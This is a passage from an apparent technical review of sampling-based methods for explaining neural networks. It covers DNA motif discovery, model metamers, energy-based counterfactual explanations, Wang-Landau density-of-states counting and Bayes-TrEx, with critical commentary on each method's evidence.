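This separation matters when we summarise samples by counting letters. If we drew uniformly from all eight sequences in class 1, A, C, G and T would each appear in second position a quarter of the time, so the second letter would look irrelevant. In the six sequences like AA, the second letter is never G, so the counts show that it matters. Centring the distribution on one input helps here, but letter counts can still hide interactions between positions.

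### Finding a binding site

CTCF binds to DNA at sites that share a recognisable pattern, or motif. The second network learned to distinguish 101-letter sequences centred on measured binding sites from shuffled versions of them, with an AUROC of 0.978. Finnegan and Song explained 2,500 sequences it had correctly classified as bound. In the two examples they plotted, the sampled letters were close to uniform along most of the sequence and strongly non-uniform in one short interval. These intervals matched the known CTCF motif in a motif database, in one case as it reads on the opposite DNA strand.

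A larger comparison used MEME and FIMO, two standard programs that find motifs without a neural network, to locate a 19-letter motif in 1,652 of the sequences. For the sampling method, the predicted location was the 19-letter window where the sampled letter frequencies differed most from uniform, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For saliency maps and DeepLIFT, it was the window with the largest score. All three methods found the right place in most cases, but sampling put significantly more of its windows within zero to four letters of the location found by MEME and FIMO.

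The comparison shows agreement with other software, which can also be wrong. FIMO searched only one strand, so some of the 848 sequences left out may contain the motif on the other strand. But the samples have a practical advantage over importance scores because their letter frequencies are already in the form that other motif software uses.

They take far longer to produce. One CTCF sequence took 181 seconds on a four-core processor, compared with 0.64 milliseconds for DeepLIFT and 0.11 milliseconds for a saliency map. At that speed, all 2,500 sequences would take more than five days, compared with under two seconds for DeepLIFT. Running the chains in parallel would shorten this, and newer samplers that use gradients to choose which letters to change might need fewer steps.

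### Measuring importance by variance

Some features involve the whole sequence, such as its total number of Gs and Cs. To measure the importance of such a feature, Finnegan and Song write it as a weighted count

V(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if position i contains one of a chosen set of letters and 0 otherwise. If V matters, the samples should keep it close to a particular value, so its variance should be smaller than under the reference.

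To turn this into a score, group the sequences by their value of V. Let f(v) be the average of exp(−βd) under the reference over all sequences with V = v. Then

P(V = v under p) ∝ P(V = v under the reference) × f(v)

If f falls quickly on both sides of its peak, a small change in V usually moves the activations far from those of x₀. Now assume that V follows a bell curve under both distributions, with variance s² in the samples and σ² under the reference. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives

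f(v) ∝ exp(−½δ(v − v*)²), where δ = 1/s² − 1/σ²

and v* is the value at which f peaks. The importance score is δ. The reference gives σ² exactly, and the samples provide an estimate of s².

For example, the number of Gs and Cs among 147 letters of yeast DNA has a variance of 147 × 0.38 × 0.62, or about 34.6, under the reference. If its variance in the samples is 20, δ is about 0.021, and f falls to 35% of its peak when the count is 10 letters away from v*.

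The central limit theorem justifies the bell curve under the reference, provided that V adds up many positions with similar weights. It doesn't apply to the samples, because the network can make their positions depend on one another, so users have to inspect the sampled values. If half the samples have 46 Gs and Cs and the other half have 66, the GC count clearly matters, but its variance is 100 and δ is negative. Finnegan and Song checked the bell-curve assumption and found it valid for features that cover many positions. A chain that hasn't mixed causes the opposite problem, since it makes s² too small and inflates δ.

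### Signals for nucleosomes

A nucleosome is a unit of DNA packaging, made of about 147 letters of DNA wrapped around a core of proteins. The third network learned from yeast data to recognise 201-letter sequences centred on a nucleosome, with an AUROC of 0.956. Biologists have linked nucleosome positions to a preference for G or C at some places and A or T about five letters further on, repeating every 10 letters. Averaged over 2,500 sequences, the sampled letter frequencies showed this 10-letter pattern more strongly than saliency maps or DeepLIFT did.

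Most individual samples lacked the rhythm. A sequence can be close to x₀ in the penultimate layer even if it has the preferred letters at only some of the places. Different samples use different places, so the full pattern appears only in the average. Most real yeast nucleosome sequences also lack a significant 10-letter rhythm.

For GC content, Finnegan and Song calculated δ for 1,000 sequences and compared each value with δ for 300 dummy features. A dummy counts a randomly chosen pair of letters at each position, such as G or A at one and C or T at the next. GC content scored above the 90th percentile of the dummies in about 26% of the sequences, and they took this as the share for which the network had learned to use GC content. But if GC content were no more important than a dummy, it would still score that high in about 10% of the sequences. If GC content always scores that high when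 the network uses it and does so 10% of the time otherwise, the 26% figure implies that the network uses it for about 18% of the sequences.

Users can also search for important features without naming them first. When s² is much smaller than σ², δ is approximately 1/s², so the most important features are those that vary least across the samples. Principal component analysis can find them as the components with the lowest variance, although it is usually used to find those with the highest. For one nucleosome sequence, the lowest-variance component was concentrated three letters from the centre, and the next lowest followed the 10-letter rhythm.

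A simple classifier built from 1,200 nucleosome sequences and 1,200 others tested whether these components capture what the network uses. It compared each new sequence with every example along that example's five lowest-variance components, then took a majority vote of the 10 nearest examples. It was right on 76% of 10,500 sequences that the network had classified correctly. With five random directions per example instead, accuracy fell to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the components contain information relevant to the network's decisions, but random directions are a weak control. A comparison with five directions computed from real nucleosome sequences, without the network, would show how much the network contributes.

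### Mutated copies instead of a Markov chain

Newer work in genomics still examines many variants of one sequence, but without a Markov chain. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a method called SEAM. It makes 100,000 copies of a sequence and mutates each letter with a probability of 10%. It then computes a map of importance scores for every copy and groups copies with similar maps.

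Within each group, SEAM measures the entropy of the letters at each position. An entropy near zero means that nearly every copy in the group has the same letter, so that letter is essential to whatever the group has in common. A neutral position should have an entropy of about 0.63 bits at a 10% mutation rate, the amount that random mutation alone produces. A higher entropy means that mutations have disrupted a motif at that position. Finnegan and Song also infer importance from reduced variation, but their samples are centred on the original sequence only, whereas SEAM also describes the alternatives that mutations can produce. For example, in one fruit-fly sequence, a single mutation turned a site for an activating protein into one for a repressor and sharply lowered the predicted activity.

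The copies are independent, so mixing is not an issue, but SEAM explores only the neighbourhood of one sequence. On average, a library of 100,000 copies contains a given pair of letter changes about 111 times, but a given set of four only about 0.12 times. A Markov chain can build up such combinations one accepted change at a time. SEAM also starts from per-letter importance scores, so it can miss complicated interactions, as Seitz and colleagues acknowledge. Recomputing the scores for every copy reduces this problem. In a human promoter (a region where the copying of a gene into RNA begins), Seitz and colleagues found two mutations that did little separately but together reversed the predicted direction of that copying.

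They also found a diffuse background signal that barely changed when the sequence mutated. At one human promoter, it followed GC content. The signal was similar in networks trained on two laboratory measurements, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of either measurement.

### Model metamers

The review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* groups the maximum-entropy method with an earlier image method by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which used gradient descent to reconstruct a picture from the hidden activations it produced in a network. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used such reconstructions to test whether networks match human perception. In human vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical. A model metamer is an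 input that differs from a natural image or sound but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network.

To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues started from white noise and followed the gradient that reduces the distance between its activations and those of the natural input. They accepted the result only if the activations matched far better than those of random pairs and the network gave both inputs the same label. The energy resembles Finnegan and Song's, without the class weights. But each run is an optimisation that ends at one input, and Feather and colleagues note that the procedure is not guaranteed to sample the set of metamers uniformly.

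People sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. For all ten standard networks in the main tests, people recognized fewer metamers from deeper stages and were close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The result was the same for image networks trained without labels and for two speech networks, where people picked the spoken word from a list of 793.

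If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise every metamer, so finding unrecognisable ones is enough to reject that claim, even if the search sampled unevenly. Uneven sampling could still affect comparisons between networks, because the search may reach unrecognisable metamers more easily in one than in another. Unrecognisable metamers show that the network's activations are compatible with noise-like images as well as with the original photograph, which matches them perfectly, so the network hasn't necessarily lost the object.

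Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but training on equally large random changes did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Adversarially trained networks that resisted attacks better did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, found another limit to this benefit. Their search starts from an image that strongly activates a class unit and looks for images that differ from it as much as possible at a chosen layer while the unit's response stays the same. When they maximised the difference in pixels, people and other networks recognised the images from an adversarially trained network better than those from an ordinary one. Maximising the difference in a deep layer reduced this advantage, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder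 to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. However, the unit's response was only loosely matched, falling by 34% on average in their validation with pixel differences. They also used an image generator trained on natural pictures, which Feather and colleagues had deliberately avoided because it can make metamers look more natural than the network requires.

### Metamers shared between networks

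Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard image network. Across network stages, other networks recognised largely the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion. It generated metamers by matching the activations of several networks at once, switching between the networks every few steps. With a suitable optimiser, the late-stage metamers could look natural and recognisable.

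Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, measured how well metamers carry over between networks. They used 80 image classifiers from 15 families to predict brain-scan responses to photographs in two visual areas, then made 9,000 images that preserved one family's predictions. An error of 0 means the predicted responses are identical, and an error of 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 within the family that produced the image and 0.413 in other families. So changes that one family ignores usually affect the others, but much less than swapping in an unrelated photograph would. Most of the variation came from general tendencies of each family, such as producing images that carry over well. The study compared only predictions and did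 not scan anyone looking at the metamers.

### Varied images with the same representation

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, came closer to the maximum-entropy method by drawing many natural-looking images that share one representation. They studied a network trained to remove noise from small ImageNet photographs. Its middle block has 512 channels, and averaging each over the whole image gives a representation of 512 numbers. Their sampler alternates between adjusting the image until its 512 numbers match those of a chosen photograph and removing some noise, which moves the image towards the network's learned distribution of photographs.

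For each photograph they generated eight images. These shared the photograph's overall layout and many small details but were not copies, and they varied more for some photographs than for others. The eight images differ in information that the 512 numbers leave out. In Gibbs terms, the energy is again a distance between activations, but the reference is natural images instead of white noise.

The features the images share may come from the image model instead of the 512 numbers, as with other learned image models. The sampler, like classifier guidance, also doesn't guarantee that it draws images in the right proportions, so a feature that all eight share might be missing from other images with the same 512 numbers.

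## Counterfactual explanations drawn from the model's own distribution

An applicant whom a bank's network has turned down for a loan usually wants to know what would have changed the answer. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that would have received a different prediction, such as the same application with monthly expenses 10% lower. The standard way to find one, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, starts from the original input x and uses gradient descent to minimise

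−log p(y⁺∣x′) + λ · distance(x, x′)

where y⁺ is the class the applicant wants. The first term changes the prediction, and the second keeps the changes small.

### Plausible advice and faithful advice

Many changes would turn a rejected loan application into an approved one. Pezzali (2024), in *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?*, gives the example of an applicant called Alice. Staying in her job for another year is plausible advice, because a colleague with slightly longer service has just got a loan, but earning the entire GDP of the Netherlands is not. Faithfulness depends on the network, so if the network has learned that tall people usually get loans, a faithful counterfactual makes Alice taller.

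*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) defines a plausible counterfactual as a draw from p(x∣y⁺), the true distribution of inputs in the target class, and a faithful one as a draw from the network's own distribution for that class. The paper uses the negative logit as the energy, so the network's distribution is proportional to exp(s_y⁺(x)), which is the one-logit construction with a flat reference.

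They show why the difference matters with three existing methods, each of which turned a handwritten 9 into an image that a small network confidently classified as a 7. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method by Schut and others, which only reduces the network's uncertainty, produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of a separately trained image generator, produced the most convincing 7, though its shape may have come from the generator rather than from the network being explained.

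### How ECCCo searches

Their own method, ECCCo, adds two terms to the search objective:

−log p(y⁺∣x′) + λ₁ · distance(x, x′) − λ₂ s_y⁺(x′) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

The third term is the energy. The last, Ω, penalises uncertain predictions. It comes from conformal prediction, a technique that replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. The procedure has four steps:

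1. For each example in a held-out labelled set, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gives the correct label.
2. Find the cut-off that, say, 95% of these values do not exceed. The prediction set for a new input then contains every label for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the cut-off.
3. Start at x and follow the gradient of the objective downhill. Ω is a smoothed measure of the size of the prediction set, so it is larger when the network can't rule out either "approve" or "reject".
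4. Stop when the gradient is close to zero or the steps run out.

Once the network is confident, the classification and conformal terms fade, but the energy term keeps pushing the logit up. For the tabular data, λ₁ and λ₂ were both 0.1, so if the distance penalty grows in proportion to the distance, the search then continues as long as each further unit of distance raises the logit by more than one point. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots.

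The definition of faithfulness requires a random draw, but this search adds no noise. It ends at a single low-energy input, usually close to x.

### Measuring faithfulness with SGLD

Unfaithfulness is the counterfactual's average distance from inputs generated for the target class with SGLD. Implausibility is its average distance from real members of that class. Lower is better for both.

The SGLD chains start from random values and run for 500 steps with JEM's settings, which give a nominal temperature of 1/20,000. Over the whole run, the noise moves each value by only about 0.22. The outputs resemble those of a search for low energy more than samples at T = 1.

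An average distance also favours central points. If the samples follow a high-dimensional Gaussian, a new sample is about 1.4 times as far from the others as the centre is. A counterfactual that met the definition exactly would therefore score worse than the centre, even though the centre is not a typical sample.

### Where plausibility improved and where it fell

The experiments used three synthetic datasets, three tables about housing and credit, and two collections of small images. The networks were small ordinary classifiers, JEMs, ensembles of five ordinary classifiers or five JEMs, and LeNet for the images. The results below are for California Housing, a table of house values. ECCCo+ is a variant of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary.

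| Method | Ordinary ensemble: unfaithfulness | Ordinary ensemble: implausibility | JEM ensemble: unfaithfulness | JEM ensemble: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without energy | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo without conformal term | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
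| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Nearly all of ECCCo's effect comes from the energy term. With JEMs, it made counterfactuals both more faithful and more plausible than Wachter's. With ordinary networks, it improved faithfulness by about 9% but raised implausibility by 72%. On Give Me Some Credit, a table of borrowers, implausibility for the ordinary ensemble more than doubled, from 0.95 to 2.13. On handwritten digits, it rose from 0.344 to 0.420 for a small ordinary network, while unfaithfulness barely changed, from 0.247 to 0.243.

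A reviewer called the low plausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals for ordinary networks the paper's major weakness. In a draft reply in the project's code repository, Altmeyer argued that low plausibility is useful because it shows that the network has learned implausible explanations and needs improving. The paper makes the stronger claim that ECCCo's counterfactuals are plausible if and only if the network has learned plausible explanations.

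Pezzali, in a thesis that Altmeyer co-supervised, found little support for such a close link. For each of eight combinations of dataset and architecture, Pezzali trained 10 JEMs and correlated the implausibility of their counterfactuals with their generative loss, the energy of real data minus that of generated samples. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.51, whereas a strong link would give values near 1. JEMs gave clearly more plausible counterfactuals than ordinary networks in two of the eight combinations, and clearly less plausible ones in two others. However, Pezzali left out the conformal term and did not tune the penalties. The generative loss is also a poor measure of a generator, since the energy gap can close even when the sampling chains never converge. The thesis is therefore better evidence that ECCCo's results depend on the set-up than that generative training doesn't help.

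### Advice to grow taller from a network that ignores height

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the predictions, which undermines the definition of faithfulness. Suppose a network's decisions depend only on debt, but its logits for "approve" and "reject" both rise by five points for each unit of height. Wachter's search would leave height unchanged, since it cancels from the predictions. ECCCo's energy term, with a weight of 0.1, improves the objective by 0.5 for each unit of height, while the distance penalty worsens it by only 0.1, so ECCCo's counterfactual would make Alice taller. The SGLD samples would be tall too, so the measure would rate the counterfactual as faithful.

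An ordinary network's ECCCo counterfactual may therefore be implausible only because training did not constrain the shift. The ordinary California ensemble was slightly more accurate than the JEM ensemble, at 88% against 86%. The definition makes more sense for JEMs, because their training does constrain the shift.

The paper doesn't discuss this problem. A reviewer objected that the distribution for a class is unknown and hard to learn, and Pat Alt replied that learning such distributions is the core task of generative modelling. That reply is reasonable for the real distribution, but a network trained only to predict labels has not been trained to learn it.

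### Is the test circular?

An early version of ECCCo directly penalised the same unfaithfulness measure that the experiments used to judge it. A reviewer said this biased the results. Pat Alt answered "This is true", and added that Wachter's method is biased towards small changes in the same way. The team then replaced the penalty with the energy term. According to their notes on the revision, *Author Response*, the benchmarks were no longer biased.

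In a later, more cautious draft reply, pat-alt concedes that ECCCo still has an advantage on this measure, and points out that no other established measure of faithfulness exists. In ECCCo's defence, pat-alt also notes that it does well even on networks that were not trained to model their inputs, and that ECCCo-L1, the version that penalises the measure directly, does better still.

The first result doesn't remove the circularity, because the energy term and SGLD both follow the gradient of the same logit regardless of how the network was trained. If the logit has a large region of high values, both will tend to move inputs toward it.

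The second result seems to come from a difference in measurement. ECCCo and ECCCo-L1 have the same objective when their faithfulness penalties are switched off. In that setting, their counterfactuals for the ordinary California ensemble had the same average implausibility (1.16), average size of change (1.08) and success rate, but the reported unfaithfulness was 4.05 for ECCCo and 1.24 for ECCCo-L1. Switching on the direct penalty lowered ECCCo-L1's figure only to 1.23, so most of its apparent advantage does not come from the penalty.

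Comparing counterfactuals with samples from a well-mixed chain at T = 1 would be a more independent test, but it would not resolve the problem of the shift.

### Training against counterfactuals

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the network instead of the search. Each pass through the data includes these steps:

1. Pick some training inputs, and for each one pick a target class other than the predicted one.
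2. Run a counterfactual search, by default for up to 30 steps, until the probability of the target class reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.
3. Pair each finished counterfactual x′ with a real member x⁺ of the target class, and add E(x⁺, y⁺) − E(x′, y⁺) to the loss.
4. Take an unfinished counterfactual from early in each search, before any feature has changed by more than a small limit, and train the network to give it the original label.

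Counterfactuals thus replace the SGLD samples in contrastive divergence. Dual Adversarial Training similarly uses images from noise-free gradient steps. The energy difference compares logits at two inputs, so it constrains the common shift. But counterfactual searches start at real inputs and often stop as soon as the prediction changes, so the energy far from the data may remain almost unconstrained.

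The method can also make the network rely less on features that people can't change, such as age. When it pairs a counterfactual with a real input, it copies the counterfactual's age into the real input. The two then have the same age, so the network has to use other features to separate them. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this reduces a linear classifier's relative sensitivity to the protected feature if the classes are normally distributed with the same independent spread in every feature.

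They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets, using ECCCo without its conformal term to generate the counterfactuals. The table gives percentage reductions for the five real datasets, so a negative number is an increase. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Dataset | Implausibility, average distance | Implausibility, whole distribution | Size of change needed, some features protected |
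|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | (0) | 34 | (4) |
| California Housing | 11 | 63 | 44 |
| Credit card defaults | 10 | 50 | −18 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 25 | 66 |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | (−70) | −35 |

The second column compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real inputs. It is zero only if the two distributions match, so it doesn't reward central points. Both plausibility measures use real data instead of SGLD samples, which avoids the circularity in the faithfulness test.

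However, the averages include only searches that reached the target class. After counterfactual training, the success rate without protected features fell from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on credit card defaults. The failed searches may have been the hardest cases, and leaving them out could make the new networks look better than they are. The experiments also don't include a JEM trained with SGLD, so they don't show that counterfactuals work better than the samples they replace.

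The effect on protected features was mixed. A separate measure of the network's sensitivity to age fell to zero for credit card defaults and by about a third for Adult. For Give Me Some Credit it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, although the changes applicants needed became much smaller. Altmeyer and colleagues also acknowledge that protecting age doesn't stop a network from using other features that carry similar information.

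Robustness improved more consistently. Under attacks that changed each feature by up to 0.1, the accuracy of some ordinary networks dropped almost to zero, while the counterfactually trained ones stayed much more accurate. The energy difference and the training on unfinished counterfactuals each improved robustness on their own, and using both improved it most. Accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially only for Give Me Some Credit. The ordinary network's accuracy on that dataset also dropped especially fast under attack, and the team suspects that the network had relied on meaningless associations in the data.

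## Counting the inputs that receive each score

A counterfactual shows that one altered input gets a different prediction, but not how many other inputs would get it too. To find out, we can ask how a network's scores are spread over all possible inputs. Sort every input into narrow bins by score, and let n(s) be the number of inputs in the bin at s. This is the density of states. Under a uniform reference, it gives the partition function at every temperature from a sum with one term per bin:

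Z(T) = Σ n(s) exp(s/T)

The logit of a two-class network with a single output is log[p(1∣x)/p(0∣x)], so the predictions determine n(s). When a network has several logits, adding the same amount to all of them for an input doesn't change the prediction, so training leaves that amount arbitrary. If we count inputs by one of these logits, the arbitrary amount can change n(s).

### Flattening the histogram

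Ordinary sampling gives almost no information about rare scores. In the earlier example, where the score of a 100-bit string is its number of ones, only about one in 6.5 × 10¹⁶ uniformly drawn strings has 90 or more ones. Gibbs sampling at T = 1 mostly returns strings with 64 to 82 ones. Lowering the temperature shifts this range, but each temperature covers only a narrow range of scores.

Fugao Wang and David Landau's algorithm, published in 2001, covers the whole range in one run by penalising scores it has already visited. It keeps a running estimate S(s) of log n(s), which starts at zero for every bin, and a histogram of visits. Each step goes as follows:

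1. Propose a change from x to x′, for example by flipping a random bit.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(S(s(x)) − S(s(x′)))).
3. Add log f to S for the bin the chain is now in, whether or not it moved, and count a visit there.

The modification factor f usually starts at e (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026), so each visit initially adds 1 to S. Raising S for a score makes inputs with that score less likely to come up again, which forces the chain to visit all scores equally often (*Exploring Network Structure with the Density of States*, 2024).

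Strings of three bits are few enough to check by hand. One string has no ones, three have one, three have two, and one has three. Here is a possible run from 000:

| Step | Proposal | Chance of acceptance | Outcome | S for 0, 1, 2 and 3 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | moves | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 1 | moves | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 010 | 1 | moves | 0, 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 011 | 1 | moves | 0, 2, 2, 0 |
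| 5 | 111 | 1 | moves | 0, 2, 2, 1 |
| 6 | 101 | e⁻¹ = 0.37 | stays | 0, 2, 2, 2 |
| 7 | 110 | 1 | moves | 0, 2, 3, 2 |

At step 6, the penalty on strings with two ones keeps the chain at 111, which a uniform random walk would have left at once. The estimates are still crude compared with the correct values of log n(s), which are 0, 1.10, 1.10 and 0. They can't settle while every visit changes one of them by 1, so once the histogram of visits is roughly flat, the algorithm clears it, halves log f and continues from the current S. At the end we add a constant to S so that the counts sum to the known total of 8.

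With the correct S, the chain targets a distribution proportional to 1/n(s(x)). Since each bin contains n(s) inputs, every bin has the same total probability. In the three-bit example, the chain spends a quarter of its time at 111, even though it is only one of eight strings.

*Density of states in neural networks* uses this algorithm for its count over weights, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* uses it to count weight settings by training and test accuracy.

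### Gradient proposals

Random pixel changes are too inefficient for a real image classifier. A chain that starts among images of static keeps proposing more static, even when the penalty would favour other images. Liu and colleagues' *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* replaces the random proposals with those of Gibbs-With-Gradients, which uses the gradient to choose which pixel to change.

The chain's current log probability is −S(s(x)), so the gradient it needs is

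∇ₓ[−S(s(x))] = −S′(s) ∇ₓ s(x)

where S′ is the slope of the estimated log count. If high scores are rarer, S′ is negative and the gradient favours changes that raise the score. After many visits to high scores the slope can reverse, and the same formula favours changes that lower it. S is a histogram, so the team interpolated between its bins to get a slope. The acceptance probability becomes

min(1, exp(S(s(x)) − S(s(x′))) · q(x∣x′)/q(x′∣x))

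with the proposal ratio from Metropolis–Hastings. The updates to S and f stay the same. The team did not prove that the combined method converges.

They first checked the method on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels (2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible images). After normalisation, the estimated histogram for a small convolutional network almost exactly matched the one from full enumeration. The network had 99.7% test accuracy at telling 0s from 1s. The histogram had one broad peak around a logit of −5, although one might have expected a peak at zero for meaningless images and smaller peaks on either side for the digits.

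The main experiments again used only the 0s and 1s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A positive logit meant that the network classified the image as a 1. A convolutional network with 97.8% test accuracy gave the test images logits between −20 and 12. The gradient sampler covered logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds of updates, while the original algorithm had covered only −55 to −53 after 60 million steps, which took about ten days.

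Most images had logits near −55, at the bottom of this range, and the estimated count fell steadily as the logit rose. The team estimated that images at −20 were e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than those at the peak, and that images at 18 were e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer. The second figure is impossible because there are only 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, so even a score that only one image receives can't be more than e⁴³⁴⁷ times rarer than the peak. The estimates had evidently not converged, and the check on 25 pixels did not guarantee accuracy on 784, so the direction of the trend is more believable than its size.

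The team drew 200 images from each five-point range of logits, with 50,000 pixel changes between draws. They found no recognisable digits in the groups they inspected at the lowest and highest logits. Images with higher logits more often had black backgrounds, so the network may rely on how dark the background is. A ResNet-18 with 100% test accuracy showed similar patterns, but its histogram had an abrupt change near −33 that was hard for the sampler to cross, and the team drew no conclusions about its counts.

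Dark noise would vastly outnumber well-formed 1s in these samples even if both got high logits, so the samples don't show that the convolutional network ignores the shape of a digit.

### Precision over every possible image

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OmniInput*, turned these counts into a way to evaluate classifiers. They sampled images from each bin and had people rate from 0 to 1 how well each image fitted the target class. If r(s) is the average rating in a bin, the precision of a classifier that accepts every image with a score of at least λ is

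Σ r(s) n(s) / Σ n(s)

with both sums over s ≥ λ. The numerator is the number of accepted images that people would also accept. Recall is this number divided by the total number of true members of the class. Nobody knows that total, but it is the same for every network, so the numerators alone are enough to rank them.

The networks, which again had to recognise 1s, all did well on ordinary test images, yet they differed sharply over the whole input space:

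| Network | Precision and recall | Typical images with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained with added noise | Both relatively high | 1s covered in noise |
| Fully connected network | Second best | 0s with light and dark reversed |
| ResNet, trained as a generative model | Good precision, low recall | Clearer and more varied 1s |
| Convolutional network | Precision near zero | Unstructured, dark backgrounds |

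Another ResNet distinguished aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 93.34% test accuracy, but its precision was also almost zero across 299 bins of about 100 images each. A language model that classified film reviews reached 91% on its test set, but the texts it scored highly were mostly ungrammatical strings of positive words.

FID was a poor substitute for human ratings. At high logits, people rated the noise-trained ResNet's images 0.9 and the convolutional network's images 0, but the two sets had similar FID scores of 360 and 346.

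The team found that 40 to 50 ratings per bin gave a stable curve. But when counts differ by factors like e¹⁰⁰, precision depends almost entirely on the most populous bin above the threshold. The recall ranking is less certain, because fifty ratings are too few to distinguish a bin where one in a million images is a 1 from a bin with no 1s. Even at one in a million, a bin of e²⁰⁰⁰ images contains far more 1s than a bin of e¹⁰⁰⁰ images that are all 1s.

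### Whether every input should count equally

*OmniInput* treats every possible image as equally important. It justifies this on the grounds that deployed networks can receive any input, including attack patterns that look like noise, and that people bring their own biases to choosing test sets. Low precision does show that a high score is poor evidence that an image shows a 1 when nothing is known about where the image came from. It also helps explain why a search that starts from noise often produces an image that still looks like noise.

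The number of inputs that receive each score measures neither the error rate in ordinary use nor the difficulty of a deliberate attack. A camera almost never produces a uniformly random image, so failures on such images are weak evidence about ordinary errors. Attackers do choose unusual inputs, but they need only one that works, and the number of others matters mainly if they search at random.

Several of the same researchers later compared language models on a narrower set of inputs in *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024). Most token sequences are random, so they counted only texts to which a model gives a fairly low negative log-likelihood. They also set a lower limit, because the very lowest values belong to repetitive text. To get the counts, they sampled from Gibbs distributions at several temperatures and reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling of probable texts.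 They drew a set of texts from each model and scored it with the other, so neither model alone determined which texts were compared. However, texts to which both models wrongly assign a low probability are in neither set.

### Choosing the prediction and the data

*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) samples realistic inputs that produce a chosen prediction. The user supplies a model of realistic inputs, p₀(x), and the target prediction, such as complete confidence in "coat" or an even split between the digits 1 and 7.

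Inputs that match a target exactly may have zero total probability, and a sampler gets no gradient to guide it towards them. Booth and colleagues therefore accepted near misses. For a target confidence u in class y, they sampled from

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(−(p(y∣x) − u)²/(2σ²))

with σ = 0.05. This is a Gibbs distribution whose energy is the squared distance from the target. If the target is 1, an input with a confidence of 0.9 gets 14% of the weight of an exact match, and one with 0.5 gets practically none. For an ambiguous prediction, one term penalises any difference between the two chosen classes, and another keeps their probabilities near a half and the rest near zero.

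The sampler changed the codes that an image generator takes as input, rather than pixels. For images of digits and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), the generator was a GAN or a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. For CLEVR, which contains computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, the code listed the objects and their positions.

Leaving one class out of the data model makes the method search for confident mistakes. In one CLEVR scene containing only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. A saliency map highlighted a small red cylinder, and removing that cylinder cut the confidence to 0.1%. The method also produced scenes in which the classifier wrongly predicted two cylinders, an error that did not occur in the 15,000 test images. Test sets were generally a poor source of such mistakes. Of the 84 apparent confident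 errors among 10,000 MNIST test images, 60 were due to wrong labels.

Ambiguous digits were also rare in the test set, where 12 images covered 10 of the 45 pairs of digits. Bayes-TrEx found ambiguous images for 38 pairs with a variational autoencoder, whose images are blurry, but rarely succeeded with a GAN, whose images are sharper. To test whether the sampler was at fault, the team trained a classifier to be undecided between neighbouring digits, and sampling from the GAN then worked for all ten pairs they tried. They concluded that the ordinary classifier is seldom undecided about sharp images. However, the control shows only that the sampler can find ambiguous images when they are plentiful, which is easier than finding rare ones.

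They also compared two classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers and applied to MNIST. A method for adapting to the new images raised overall accuracy from 61% to 71%, but among high-confidence samples the adapted classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the original. With 100 labelled samples per classifier, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Bayes-TrEx produces examples of a behaviour but does not estimate how often it occurs. It samples from the data model reweighted by the target, and the frequency is the normalising constant of that distribution. Booth and colleagues left the coverage of each set of inputs to future work.

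### The probability of a rare token

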